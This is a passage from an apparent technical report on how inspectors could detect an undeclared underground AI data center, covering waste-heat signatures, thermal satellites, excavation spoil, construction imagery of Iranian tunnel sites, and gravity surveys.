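A military base may not ship any product, so analysts can't always compare its electricity use with its output. Demand at an ordinary base rises and falls each day with activity in its housing, offices and workshops, but demand at a weapons laboratory or an enrichment plant may not. American plans to put power plants and data centers on bases will also make large supplies there more common. Analysts can still compare the supply with what else is on the base. For example, a steady 100 MW supply to a base with only a barracks and an ammunition store would need another explanation.

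## Following the waste heat

With a grid connection, the 100 MW example has to get rid of 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs. An aluminium smelter stores part of its energy in the metal it ships, but a data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat on the site. Even the energy in moving air and in the light inside optical cables soon becomes heat.

The heat can go into air, water or rock. When air or water carries it away,

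$$Q = \rho\, c\, F\, \Delta T$$

where $Q$ is the heat in watts, $\rho$ the density of the fluid, $c$ its specific heat, $F$ the flow in cubic metres per second and $\Delta T$ the rise in temperature in kelvins (K, the same size as degrees Celsius). For a given amount of heat, only the product of flow and temperature rise is fixed. A site can release a small flow of hot fluid or a large flow of lukewarm fluid, and the choice strongly affects which sensors could detect it.

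### Air and evaporation

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 K takes about 1,200 joules. If the example data center warms its cooling air by 15 K, it needs about 5,500 m³ of air every second. At 10 metres per second, that flow requires about 550 m² of exhaust openings and about the same area of intakes. The road tunnel into Lefdal has a cross-section of 119 m², so the data center would need nearly five such tunnels for exhaust and about as many for intake.

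The real airflow could be larger. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air-cooled equipment discharges air 8 to 14 K warmer than its surroundings. With that temperature difference, the example facility would need 6,000 to 10,700 m³ of air a second.

Cooling by evaporating water needs much less air. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) notes that liquid cooling often ends in cooling towers outside the building. Fans in the towers draw air past warm water, and part of the water evaporates. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat. The example site would evaporate 42 kg a second, or 3,600 m³ a day, about as much as 24,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. Towers also have to drain some water to keep salts from building up. If the drained water is a quarter of the intake, the site needs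 4,800 m³ a day.

The cooling towers can be compact. On one building at a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that together they could remove 210 MW of heat. At 15 MW per fan, the example needs seven fans, with a total opening of about 170 m². An analyst looking for huge air shafts could overlook them, but in cold weather their moist exhaust can form a white plume that an ordinary camera can photograph.

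### Rivers, lakes and the sea

Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. A site that warms river water by 5 K needs only about 4.8 m³ a second, which would fit through a pipe 1.75 metres across at 2 metres per second. Lefdal and Rennesøy already use fjord water for cooling.

Once the warm water has mixed with the whole river, the temperature rise in kelvins is about 24 divided by the river's flow in cubic metres per second. A small river of 20 m³ a second would warm by 1.2 K, one of 100 m³ by 0.24 K, and one of 1,000 m³ by 0.02 K, which is too little to detect. Near the outfall, before it mixes, the warm water is still close to 5 K warmer than the river.

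A lake with little flow through it has to lose the heat from its surface, typically about 30 watts more per square metre for every kelvin it warms. If it received 100 MW of waste heat, a lake of 1 km² would settle about 3.3 K above its natural temperature, and one of 10 km² about 0.3 K above.

### Why the rock can't absorb it

A mountain has an enormous capacity for heat, but heat moves through rock very slowly. If a wall stays $\Delta T$ warmer than the rock behind it, the heat entering each square metre after a time $t$ is

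$$q = \frac{k\,\Delta T}{\sqrt{\pi \alpha t}}$$

where $k$ is the rock's thermal conductivity and $\alpha$ its thermal diffusivity, a measure of how fast warmth spreads. Take a conductivity of 3 W/mK, a diffusivity of $10^{-6}$ m²/s and a wall 20 K warmer than the rock. The flux is 115 watts per square metre after a day, 21 after a month and 6 after a year, because the rock next to the wall has warmed up. To lose 100 MW at the end of that year, the site would need about 17 km² of wall.

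The example has far less than that. If its halls are 20 metres wide, their floors, ceilings and side walls add up to about 56,000 m², or 0.056 km². After a year these surfaces would be absorbing about 0.3 MW, a third of 1% of the heat. The formula is for a flat wall, and heat spreads somewhat more easily from a tunnel, which might raise the figure by half. Walls 60 K warmer than the rock would triple it. Even with both adjustments, the rock would absorb only about 1.5 MW.

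The slow movement of heat through rock also prevents thermal cameras from detecting the halls from above. Heat takes roughly $L^2/\alpha$ to cross rock of thickness $L$ and thermal diffusivity $\alpha$, which is nearly 30 years for 30 metres of overburden (the rock and soil above an underground hall) and about 300 years for 100 metres. An analyst therefore has to look for the places where air or water carries the heat out.

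Stored water can hold the heat for a while. Warming a cubic metre by 20 K takes 84 megajoules, so the example site would heat 1.2 m³ a second, or about 103,000 m³ a day. A reservoir with the same volume as all the site's rooms, 160,000 m³, would last 37 hours. The shortest training run considered earlier for this site, $10^{25}$ operations in four days, would need about 410,000 m³, and a year of running would need 38 million. The site would also have to cool the reservoir before reusing it, which adds to the heat it releases later. Storage could therefore make a running site look cold in a single image, but not for weeks.

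| Route | What 100 MW needs | Signature | Suitable sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm air | 5,500 m³ a second at 15 K | Warm grilles, fans or portals | High-resolution thermal satellite, drone |
| Evaporation | 3,600 m³ of water a day | Fans, white plume, water intake | Thermal and ordinary imagery |
| River | 4.8 m³ a second at 5 K | Warm outfall, gaps in winter ice | High-resolution thermal satellite, aircraft, thermometers downstream |
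| Lake | 1 km² of surface at 3.3 K | A lake warmer than its neighbours | Landsat |
| Sea | 4.8 m³ a second at 5 K | Surface plume in calm or shallow water | Landsat, aircraft |
| Rock | 17 km² of wall after a year | None at the surface for decades | None |
| Stored water | 103,000 m³ a day at 20 K | A pause in the heat, then more of it | Repeated images |

### What thermal sensors can detect

The American Landsat satellites record heat in pixels 100 metres across, each covering 10,000 m². HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so more than 800 of its pixels would fit into one of Landsat's. SatVu's chief executive said in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) that his company can see a vehicle, while the operators of the older satellites can see a building. Suppose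 the example has 550 m² of exhaust grilles, all 15 K warmer than the ground around them. If they all lie in one Landsat pixel, they raise its average by about 0.8 K, which ordinary differences between rock, grass and concrete could easily mask. In a HotSat-2 image, the same grilles would cover about 45 pixels at nearly the full 15 K.

The thermal-imaging satellite HotSat-2 records the temperature of outside surfaces. It can't see through walls, as SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* points out. Dry air is also almost transparent in the infrared bands that such cameras use, so at an exhaust they mainly detect the metal and rock that the air has heated.

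The published examples are encouraging for sites whose location is already known. SatVu (2025) released an image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, and says the heat of the chillers and transformers clearly distinguishes active parts of the site from dormant ones. SatVu was describing its own product, and the chillers were on open roofs. The site also belongs to a bitcoin miner, and an analyst couldn't tell from the heat alone that the machines weren't training AI.

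Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a trial in which analysts combined images from HotSat-2's short-lived predecessor with ordinary satellite photographs and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now likely running. The National reports that SatVu's images of Yongbyon, the North Korean nuclear complex, showed increased activity as river water cooled the reactors. Outside estimates put the heat output of Yongbyon's two reactors at about 25 MW and 100 MW, which is in the same range as large data centers. But analysts had watched Yongbyon for decades and knew which stretch of river to look at.

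Searching a whole country this way would be much harder. Stanford HAI estimates that one analyst can review about 100 km² a day. At that rate, reviewing a country of 10 million km² once would take 100,000 working days, or a year's work for about 400 analysts. Software could do most of the sorting, but there would be no known example to train it on. High-resolution thermal imagery is therefore most useful once a power line, a document or an informant has narrowed the search to a few places.

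Repeated images show how a site's temperature changes over time. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run and need cooling around the clock. The same test could work on an exhaust opening, which should stay warm at night while the rock beside it cools. A working mine would also pass, because its ventilation runs day and night, so the amount of heat is a better guide in that case. A mine that blows out 300 m³ of air a second, 15 K warmer than the winter air outside, releases about 5 MW. That much heat could be mistaken for a small cluster's, but hardly for the example's.

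Aircraft and drones can record details a few centimetres across, and their angled view of a hillside may reveal a portal hidden from satellites overhead. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft and drones need access to the airspace, which a state can refuse, and that the states most able to hide a large facility can also keep aircraft out. Drones are therefore mainly useful to inspectors who already have permission to be there.

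Inspectors could also measure air temperature. Researchers at Arizona State University mounted fast temperature sensors on cars and drove around four data centers near Phoenix, ranging from 36 to 169 MW. Air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 K warmer than air upwind, and at most 2.2 K warmer. They could detect the difference up to about 500 metres from the perimeter. The fence of a large military base may be several kilometres from its buildings, so the method would work on such a base only if the host let the car in.

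### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Ordinary photographs can show how much heat a site is built to release. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that his group focuses on cooling because it is a useful clue to power consumption, from which they can work out computing capacity and cost (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling equipment in satellite images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Its researchers then count the units and fans and measure the fans' diameter or the floor space of each unit. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Finally they calculate

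$$\text{computing power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

For the Omaha building, the result almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. Other estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, although the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate. The result also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

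Counting fans helps estimate a data center's power capacity rather than its actual use. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because equipment stands idle or needs maintenance. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling equipment on the outside, though one can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as racks draw more power, but a buried site cooled by river water would not need outside fans however much power its racks drew.

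Cooling equipment is more revealing when it looks too big for its building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 m², and that large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building, or beside a tunnel portal with no building at all, would justify a closer look. At 1 MW, the equipment no longer stands out because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same chillers.

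Epoch AI's catalogue gives some idea of how much can be found this way. It covers 96 AI data centers with 15.1 GW of computing power, an average of 157 MW each. Epoch AI estimates they held 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. A year earlier the estimate was 15%, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten used.

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and databases, then uses satellite images to confirm them. In Mississippi, for instance, its researchers had read that Amazon was building in Madison County before they searched the county and recognised the buildings. An undeclared site would have no announcement to start from, so the 45% figure does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site. The other 55% is not necessarily hidden, since the catalogue concentrates on the United States and on data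 centers that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI also warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW.

### Heat released under water

Teague and colleagues made the most careful study of detecting a data center's heat in water. They considered a 150 to 200 MW cluster on the seabed at a depth of about 35 metres, where today's small commercial seabed data centers operate, and concluded that in most open coastal water its heat would not produce a noticeable change at the surface.

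Their estimate divides the heat by the flow of water that dilutes it:

$$\Delta T = \frac{Q}{\rho\, c\, v\, w\, d}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the warmed water and $d$ the depth over which it mixes. They assumed 200 MW, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres. To keep the warming to 0.3 °C, within the natural variation of sea temperature, the current has to reach about 0.17 metres per second. Coastal currents are usually well above that. In nearly still water, with a cluster 300 metres wide and 150 MW, they calculated a rise of 0.68 °C if the heat mixes through the full 35 metres, and 2.4 °C if a warm summer layer confines it to 10 metres. They therefore think that an evader would have to avoid coves, sheltered inlets and lakes.

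For 100 MW, the same assumptions give a rise of only 0.15 °C in the moving water and 0.46 to 1.6 °C in the still water.

Heat from a buried site near the coast would mix into the sea in the same way, and if it emerged at depth in a strong current, a satellite would probably detect nothing. But Teague and colleagues assumed that the heat leaves from dozens of capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares, whereas a site on land would release all its warm water through one or a few pipes, probably near the shore. If that water spread out at the surface in a layer 2 metres deep and 50 metres wide, drifting at 0.1 metres per second, the layer would be about 2.5 °C warmer than the sea around it. That is about 17 times the temperature rise in the deep, moving water.

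Satellites followed the warm plume from a surface discharge at South Korea's Younggwang nuclear power station for up to 100 km, according to an earlier study that Teague and colleagues cite. But the station generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and, at a typical efficiency, releases about 12,000 MW of heat, 120 times as much as the example.

Teague and colleagues doubt that HotSat-2 would help at sea. It images in mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometres, but measuring sea temperature accurately requires two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for moisture in the air. Satellites that measure both of these have much coarser pixels. This may matter less for an outfall on a river or beach, because the analyst only has to compare the water at the pipe with water a few hundred metres away in the same image. The pictures of Yongbyon suggest this can work. Night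 images would be best, because reflected sunlight interferes with mid-wave measurements during the day.

An analyst has more ways to detect waste heat in a river or lake than in the open sea. A river narrower than about 200 metres rarely fills a Landsat pixel, so the reading mixes water and bank, but HotSat-2's pixels are small enough to measure the water alone. Anyone with access to the banks can compare water temperatures upstream and downstream, and if the river crosses a border, the downstream state can take readings on its own territory. In winter, if all the example's heat went into the ice, it would melt about 28,000 m³ a day, enough to clear 56,000 m² of ice half a metre thick. Some of the heat would escape to the air instead, but a patch of open water that persisted through a hard winter would be visible even in free satellite photographs.

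### Clouds, background and neighbours

Thermal cameras can't see through cloud. One of the two Landsat satellites now in service passes over each place about every eight days, or 46 times a year. If cloud hides the ground 60% of the time, that leaves about 18 usable images. Averaging them would reduce a random variation of 0.5 °C to about 0.12 °C, nearly as large as the 0.15 °C of warming expected in deep, moving water in the example. More satellites will shorten the gaps between images. OroraTech's *Hellenic Fire System Achieves First Light Over Greece* (2026) describes four small satellites, built to detect wildfires, that are to scan all of Greece twice a day.

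Averaging more images won't remove every natural pattern. The same satellites' first picture shows swirls of warmer and cooler water across the Aegean that come from currents alone. Where a current follows the coastline, such a pattern may recur in the same place, and averaging would preserve it. Images from before the suspected start date are a better check, because a natural warm patch should appear in those too.

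On land, analysts can choose conditions in which artificial heat stands out. *Estimating building energy efficiency from street view imagery* (2022) measured heat loss from houses with Landsat data, using only images taken when the ground was below 5 °C and averaging them for each building. Choosing cold-weather images would also suit a search for warm portals, because a 15 °C grille is conspicuous in January but not in July.

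A recent dispute shows how easily ordinary warm surfaces can be mistaken for waste heat. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite measurements of land surface temperature before and after thousands of data centers opened. It reported average warming of about 2 °C, with some effect up to 10 km away. If satellites could detect a data center's heat 10 km from the site, hiding the example data center would be nearly hopeless.

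The waste heat is far too small to explain the result. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, notes that most of the sites were only 10 to 20 MW, that operators power them up gradually, and that the heat drifts off in a plume instead of spreading evenly. Spread over a circle with a radius of 10 km, 20 MW comes to 0.06 watts per square metre, while sunlight averages well over 100. Judge attributes the warming to sun-heated concrete roofs and car parks. The blogger Masley agrees and thinks any large building would have the same effect. If they are right, a map of warmed land would flag every new warehouse but miss a data center built under a forest.

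Industrial neighbours create a harder problem because they actually release heat. A power station that generates 300 MW at one-third efficiency releases 600 MW through its cooling system. If the example data center shared the same outfall, the total would rise by 17%, which an analyst could easily attribute to a small increase in the station's output. Steelworks, sewage plants and hot springs also warm rivers, so a warm outfall by itself isn't evidence of a data center.

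Timing can separate some of these sources. When a power station shuts down for repairs, its outfall should return to the river's normal temperature within days, and any heat that continues must have another source. An analyst can also compare the heat with the electricity supply. A site that draws 100 MW of electricity, releases about 100 MW of heat and ships no product is much harder to explain than one with only a warm outfall. An unexplained outfall also gives inspectors a specific pipe to ask about, and Baker and colleagues expect infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

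## Reading excavation and construction from above

A site releases no waste heat until its computers are running, but someone has to dig or convert it first, and part of that work happens in the open over months or years. Satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days, so an analyst can often follow a project from the first road onwards.

### The order of the work

Underground projects tend to go through similar stages. Crews first build a road for their machines, and housing if the site is remote. They cut portals, the surface entrances of the tunnels, and dump the spoil (broken rock) nearby. Next they line the tunnels with concrete, then add ventilation shafts. Walls and guard posts often go up late, and trucks deliver the contents of the halls last.

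A tunnel complex near Behjatabad, in central Iran, went through the early stages on unusually well-documented dates. They come from a November 2026 statement by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear sites, which Lebanon24's *صور فضائية تكشف تحصينات سرية.. إيران تسرّع بناء منشأة غامضة!* (2026) reproduces. The satellite company Vantor went back through images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and found:

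- 7–12 December 2025: the first clearing, at the future entrance area
- 11 January 2026: a new road towards the future tunnels
- 3 April: the first work at the eastern tunnels
- 28 April: a spoil heap
- 12 June: work at a second group of tunnels to the west

By 24 November, sharper images showed checkpoints, a perimeter wall, at least four active tunnel entrances and what looked like a store for explosives, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026).

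Once the digging moves deeper, concrete is often the best sign that work continues. The Intel Lab, which analyses satellite images, describes a tunnel site where three concrete plants had started up by 2011. It reported no major excavation there from 2011 to 2019, but concrete production continued and arched formwork, the mould for a tunnel lining, was still in use. The 100 MW example has about 56,000 m² of floor, wall and ceiling. Lining it with concrete, assumed to be 30 centimetres thick, would take about 17,000 m³, or 2,100 mixer truckloads of 8 m³ each.

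A data center should differ from other tunnels most in its ventilation. A missile store needs fresh air only for people and vehicles, while the example data center would need far larger openings to release its heat. If river water cooled it instead, its builders would have to dig a trench for the pipes.

The final deliveries are easy to miss because they take far fewer truckloads than removing the rock. If one truck carries ten racks, the example's 1,000 racks arrive in 100 loads. Cooling equipment, cables and transformers might add a few hundred more.

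### How much rock comes out

Broken rock takes up more space than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces. The number of truckloads is

$$N = \frac{bV}{c}$$

where $V$ is the volume of the cavern, $b$ the bulking factor (loose volume divided by solid volume) and $c$ the capacity of a truck. The example's rooms take up 160,000 m³, as estimated earlier from its racks and plant. With a bulking factor of 1.5, they yield 240,000 m³ of broken rock. Trucks of 15 m³ would need 16,000 trips to remove it, or about 44 a day for a year.

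The wider range given earlier for the rooms, 120,000 to 270,000 m³, works out to 12,000 to 27,000 loads, or 33 to 74 a day. An access tunnel as large as Lefdal's would add 15,500 loads, nearly doubling the total for the example.

Even so, a single image could easily show an empty road. If the heap is 2 km from the portal and the trucks average 20 km/h, each load puts a truck on the road for 12 minutes, counting the empty return. At 44 loads spread over 24 hours, the chance that one image shows a truck there is only about 30%. The heap is a much better sign because it stays in place. At an average height of 10 metres, it would cover 24,000 m², a little over three football pitches.

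Whether such a heap would look odd depends on what else is going on nearby. The table compares the example with three ordinary projects, using assumed but realistic sizes.

| Project | Solid rock or soil removed | Truckloads | Loads per day over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro station, 200 × 20 × 25 m | 100,000 m³ | 10,000 | 27 |
| The 100 MW example | 160,000 m³ | 16,000 | 44 |
| Hydropower cavern, 200 × 25 × 50 m | 250,000 m³ | 25,000 | 68 |
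| Mine producing 5,000 tonnes a day | 680,000 m³ a year | 68,000 | 185 |

In a city building a metro line, the example would look like one or two extra stations. The mine would dig out the same amount of rock in under three months. A hydropower cavern is easier to check because it needs a river or reservoir with a large drop and usually has long water tunnels, which add to the spoil. This volume of rock is therefore suspicious in an empty valley or on a base with no known reason to dig, but it is poor evidence at a working mine.

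An analyst can also estimate a cavern's volume from the heap of excavated rock, measuring the heap's height from its shadow or from two images taken at different angles. If the bulking factor is between 1.3 and 1.7, a heap of 240,000 m³ came from a cavern of roughly 140,000 to 185,000 m³. Builders often reuse rock in roads or concrete, so the estimate is usually a minimum for the cavern's volume.

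### Pickaxe Mountain

Outside analysts have tested these methods for six years on Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, about 2 km south of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. They knew roughly where to look. In 2020, after an attack destroyed a Natanz workshop that assembled centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), the head of Iran's nuclear programme announced an underground replacement near the plant. By January 2021, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian could identify the positions of the tunnel entrances with certainty (*Update on Natanz*, 2021).

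By autumn 2022 the Natanz tunnel complex had four entrances, and digging outside had apparently stopped. But *Iran Adds Expected Fourth Tunnel Entrance to its Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) reported that one spoil heap had grown considerably since the spring. Some of the rock could have come from the new entrance, but the extent and colour of the heap suggested tunnelling deeper into the mountain. Water also appeared to be flowing from two portals, possibly a sign of construction trouble.

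The best-known estimate of the depth is 80 to 100 metres. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023) attributes it to experts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who based it on the size of the spoil heaps and other satellite data. DW (2026) attributes the same range to the Institute. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research group, objects to the method because a tunnel produces about the same amount of spoil whether it runs level, upwards or downwards.

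That objection seems right for spoil alone. The shape of the mountain is a better guide to depth, because the height of the ridge minus the height of the portal gives the overburden above a level tunnel. If the tunnel instead slopes at 5% over 500 metres, the depth changes by 25 metres. Depth matters a great deal to anyone planning to bomb the site, but much less to someone looking for a data center, since heat would take decades to pass through even 30 metres of rock.

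Estimates of the floor space are weaker still. In *Iran’s Natanz Tunnel Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) inferred from the size of the mountain that the complex could be much larger than the workshop it was meant to replace, but the mountain's size shows only that large halls would fit. The entrances put a firmer limit on how large an air-cooled data center the complex could hold. Each is about 6 metres wide and 8 metres high, so the four together have less than 200 m² of opening. The 100 MW example would need about 1,100 m² for intake and exhaust if all its heat left as warm air.

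Analysts have also disagreed about the pace of the work. CSIS concluded that Iran sped up excavation between June and September 2025, after American and Israeli strikes on its other nuclear sites. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) saw no expansion or acceleration in images from the same months, which they discuss in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. A spoil heap had changed shape, but they thought this was probably because workers were finishing one portal and covering the extension of another with rock. A changing heap can therefore mean that digging continues or that it is nearly over.

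CSIS had better evidence for 2026 because it used radar as well as photographs. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and they record how strongly the ground reflects their pulses. From January 2026, reflections grew stronger along every road at the site while the area of bare soil shrank. CSIS interprets this as traffic and hard surfaces without much new digging, which suggests a probable move from excavation to construction inside the mountain. Photographs from July and August support that interpretation, showing new concrete on the roads and portals. Crews had also flattened or removed some of the spoil by then, so a first measurement of the heaps that summer would have underestimated the size of the tunnels.

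None of this showed what was inside the mountain. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges there in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, but doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium, partly because its analysts saw only construction vehicles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* reports that David Albright, the Institute's president, considered it likely that centrifuges were already in the tunnels. A few trucks could have delivered them when no satellite was overhead, so the lack of suspicious vehicles in the images is weak evidence against his view.

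By 22 April 2026, soil blocked the two eastern entrances to Iran's Pickaxe Mountain complex, according to Ynet's *Satellite images reveal suspicious activity at secret Iranian site*. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports that images from late June showed vehicles on the roads to the western entrances. In September the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, said that satellite images showed movement around the complex, but his inspectors still did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). In late November President Trump said that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there. At that point American forces had not struck the mountain, and Iran had never let the IAEA in.

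Independent analysts also depend on companies for their sharpest satellite images. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that by April the American company Planet Labs was indefinitely withholding all its images of the Middle East from the public, at the US government's request. A government with its own satellites would not depend on such companies, but an international inspectorate might.

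### Data centers built in the open

The Federation of American Scientists used the same kind of imagery to check a surface data center that Khazna, an Emirati company, is building at Ajman. Its planned power, 20 halls of 5 MW each, is the same as that of the 100 MW example. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. Khazna said on 15 October that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which a sharper image a month later showed was the start of a road.

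The company's next claim was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna had first promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it had moved the date for the first phase to December 2026.

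Imagery could date these steps only to the interval between one usable picture and the next. The study also could not rule out that Khazna meant something else by "steel structures". The study lists eight construction stages, and the middle ones (foundations, steel, roof and cladding) would be hidden at an underground site. Pictures of open foundations can even show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, but the floor of a cavern can't be seen from above.

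The study's other case, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, is about recognising equipment and doesn't date the construction. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. A satellite image from October showed 12, along with what looks like a construction yard beside a data center that was already operating. Building work is therefore poor evidence that a site isn't running yet. xAI's rapid expansion suggests that this could matter for a hidden cluster too, since its owner could run the first halls while digging the next.

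Both addresses were public. The Federation doubts that analysts could find large data centers from scratch in this kind of imagery, because the buildings may look too generic.

### What the digging is for

The analysts dated each stage of the work at Behjatabad but could not tell what Iran was building. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Newsweek that the location and tunnel entrances resembled those of Iranian missile bases, but that it was too early to be certain. The Institute said the site's function was unclear, thought it could serve any of several military purposes, and did not rule out a nuclear one. The published signs (a road, portals, spoil, checkpoints and a wall) would fit an underground data center just as well.

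Lair could at least compare the layout with known bases. Suspicion of AI computing would have to rest on features that missile bases don't need. A new 132 kV line and a large water intake beside a 240,000 m³ spoil heap would be far stronger evidence than the heap alone.

Even after a state declares a site, inspectors may still be unable to confirm its location. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, one day before inspectors were due to visit. Bombing began on the 13th, and the visit never happened. Seventeen months later, the agency still could not confirm where the plant was, although satellites had recorded vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*).

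### Tunnels older than the agreement

A state may also have finished digging years before it signs an agreement. A smaller tunnel complex near Pickaxe Mountain dates from 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security identified it that July by two roads into the hills and piles of soil and rock. According to the institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Iran has never given a reason for it. The complex appeared dormant for more than a decade before work slowly resumed around 2020. If an agreement had begun in 2015, an analyst looking only at new images would have seen a tunnel complex that appeared abandoned.

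Archived images can fill part of this gap. Vantor's dates for Behjatabad came from images that anyone could have downloaded months earlier, but those images became useful only once somebody knew which mountain to check. Older archives are much less detailed. The spoil heap in the example would cover about 240 pixels in an image from Sentinel-2, whose archive begins in 2015. It would cover about four pixels in images from the first Landsat satellites of the 1970s, whose pixels are about 80 metres across. A portal 6 metres wide is smaller than one pixel in either. There are no satellite images of the digging of a wartime shelter like the one in Gothenburg.

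At best, analysts can use the image archive to list places where someone once dug, with a rough date and a minimum volume for each. The images can't show what a state later put inside. Lefdal's owners add new halls without excavating, and a government could do the same in an old mine or bunker. Analysts would then have no fresh spoil to measure, and would have to notice a few hundred truckloads of equipment, a new power supply or the heat.

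## Finding cavities with geophysical instruments

Even when there is no fresh spoil, a large underground hall slightly changes the gravity, vibrations and currents at the surface, because air is lighter than rock, carries sound more slowly and barely conducts electricity. A US National Academies report on surveying the subsurface notes that these measurements are indirect. The instrument records a disturbance in a field, and someone has to work out what caused it.

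In 1999, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, rated ten approaches to examining hidden underground facilities (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, *Characterization of Underground Facilities*). It put the range of seismic imaging and gravity gradiometers at about 100 metres, and the range of sensors that detect vibration or magnetic fields from machinery at about a kilometre. Only imagery, spectroscopy and lasers could be used from aircraft or satellites.

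### Weighing the missing rock

A cavity pulls less on an instrument above it than solid rock would. Directly over a spherical cavity, the shortfall is

$$\Delta g = \frac{G\rho V}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $\rho$ the density of the rock, $V$ the volume of the cavity and $r$ the distance from the instrument to its centre. Suppose all 160,000 m³ of the 100 MW example's rooms formed one sphere, centred 80 metres down in rock of 2,700 kg/m³. The missing rock would weigh 432,000 tonnes, and gravity at the surface would be lower by 0.45 milligals (mGal). One milligal is about a millionth of the Earth's normal gravity.

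Happer and colleagues put the resolution of a good stationary gravimeter at about 0.01 mGal, so a surveyor standing above this cavern could easily measure the anomaly. At an aircraft's height of 500 metres, the anomaly shrinks to about 0.009 mGal. Instruments on moving platforms resolve about 1 mGal, which is more than 100 times too coarse to detect it.

A data center would be built as halls rather than as a sphere. If the same volume is divided into ten parallel halls, each 100 metres long, 20 wide and 8 high, with 20 metres of rock between them, the peak anomaly falls to about 0.15 mGal, because most of the missing rock is no longer directly under the instrument. A stationary gravimeter could still measure that, but ordinary geology produces anomalies of the same size, for example where a broad pocket of soil is 4 metres thicker than the soil nearby. An error of half a metre in the instrument's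 measured height would have a similar effect, since gravity falls by about 0.31 mGal for every metre of height. In the mountains, the surveyor also has to subtract the pull of the surrounding slopes.

According to *Mobile and remote inertial sensing with atom interferometers* (2013), surveyors normally start a gravity search by assuming a likely shape, depth and density for the structure, then calculate how large an anomaly to expect.

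Coverage is the bigger obstacle. The sphere's anomaly drops to half its peak about 60 metres from the centre, so stations should be no more than about 50 metres apart, or 400 per square kilometre. Assuming five minutes per station, one instrument working non-stop would take 33 days to survey a 24 km² base and 38,000 years to survey a country of 10 million km².

A gradiometer does better from the air. It compares gravity at two nearby points, so the vehicle's jolts affect both readings equally and largely cancel. Gradients are measured in eötvös (E), where 1 E is a change of 0.0001 mGal per metre. From 100 metres up, the sphere would produce about 10 E and the ten halls 4 or 5 E. Happer and colleagues quoted limits of 0.5 to 1 E for instruments on ships and aircraft. They thought drones carrying gradiometers could become a powerful way to find underground sites and outline their shape. But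 hills and soil pockets also produce gradients, and the host would have to permit the flights.

### Quantum sensors and automated analysis

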